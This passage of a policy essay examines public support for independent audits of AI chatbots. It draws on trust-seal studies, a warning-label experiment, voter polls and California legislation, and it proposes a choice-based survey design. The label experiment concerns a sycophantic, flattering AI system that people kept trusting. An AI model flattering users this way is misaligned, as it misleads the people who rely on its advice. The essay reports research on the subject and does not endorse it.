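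The issuer's reputation may also explain why results differ. Wischnewski and colleagues found that seals generally didn't change trust in an AI system, but raised it among people who trusted the issuer. A seal from a new, unknown Californian auditor might therefore do little for a chatbot's sales, even if its audits are good.

Labels can also change people's opinions of a chatbot without much changing its influence. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people saw either no label or one of three warnings on a flattering AI system. A warning about sycophancy lowered moral trust in the system by 0.18 standard deviations and people's stated likelihood of using it again by 0.15, both small effects. Participants felt just as understood and cared for, and the labels had little effect on how much its advice influenced them. A teenager who sees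 a warning on a companion chatbot could likewise become slightly more sceptical and still follow its advice.

Information about quality was more useful in *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), a market experiment in which participants decided whether to rely on AI systems that might be bad ("lemons"). Partial disclosure steered people away from the lemons, but even with full disclosure they used good systems less than they should have. A published failure rate may therefore be more useful to a school or a parent than a badge.

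### What people use and vote for

Nearly two-thirds of the people in Fathom's 2026 survey used AI at least weekly, according to Axios, and 86% rated verification as important even if it slows innovation. At least half must therefore use AI weekly and consider verification important. Their AI use doesn't contradict that support, because almost no verified chatbots are available, but the lack of verification evidently hasn't stopped them from using AI.

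Usefulness seems to matter more. In an Anthropic survey, Americans were more willing to use AI for a kind of work if they thought AI did that work well. Teenagers have taken up AI even faster than they took up social media, according to Common Sense Media. Tech Policy Press' *We Make Sure Kids’ Pajamas Are Safe. Why Not Their AI?* reports that a third of teenagers say they would just as soon talk to an AI companion as to a person. A rule that made teenagers wait for a verified version would take away something many of them like.

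Few people seem likely to vote based on whether AI safety standards are independently verified. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026. In that poll, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues, and only about 2% did both. The independence of auditors is unlikely to make AI a priority for voters if the prospect of extinction doesn't.

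Balara reported a Fox News poll from the same spring in which 77% of registered voters said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. This seems to contradict Jain's result, but Fox asked about AI directly, whereas Jain's respondents had to rank it against every other issue, as voters do when they choose a candidate. AI could rise in that ranking, since 74% of AIPI's respondents expected it to become a more important political issue.

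Even groups that campaign on children's safety don't always ask for audits. The National Parents Union's *Parents Demand Real AI Guardrails* (2026) urged Congress to reject H.R. 7757, a bill the group said would gut protections for children. It listed six things parents wanted instead, including content warnings, parental controls, age checks and the preservation of stronger state laws, but independent verification was not among them.

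California legislators have acted as if public support for audits were broad but shallow. They removed audit requirements from SB 243 and SB 53, then passed Adam's Law with a weaker audit than its sponsor had proposed. These changes suggest that legislators expected more trouble from the industry than from voters. They don't prove that the public was indifferent, because voters may never have noticed the changes.

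### A better question

A more informative survey would describe a particular product and make people give something up. For example, a pollster could ask parents to choose between two versions of a chatbot that helps 13-year-olds with homework and also chats with them:

- Version A is available today. The company has tested it for child safety, but nobody else has.
- Version B is the same chatbot, available in 12 weeks for an extra $5 a year. An independent auditor has checked that it meets the state's child-safety standard.

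Respondents could also answer "neither" or "not sure". The pollster would randomly vary the delay (four weeks, 12 weeks or a year), the extra price (nothing, $5 or $20) and the product (a homework helper, a companion chatbot or a tool for medical research). The pollster would also vary whether the company chooses the auditor or the state assigns one. Some respondents should see a third version, available today while an independent body monitors it, because Fathom found the public split between verification before launch and faster release with monitoring.

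The results would show how much delay people accept. Suppose 70% chose the verified version with a delay of four weeks, 58% with 12 weeks and 34% with a year. Support would then drop below half at a delay of about six months. Legislators would find that much more useful than knowing that a majority favors safety in general.

A survey would need about 1,570 choices at each delay to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between two delays. If each person made five choices, testing three delays would take roughly 1,000 people, about the size of AIPI's survey, or somewhat more because one person's choices tend to be similar.

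The pollster could also give some participants $20 and let them spend part of it on a subscription to the verified version. Their choices would be harder to dismiss as polite agreement, because they would keep whatever they didn't spend.
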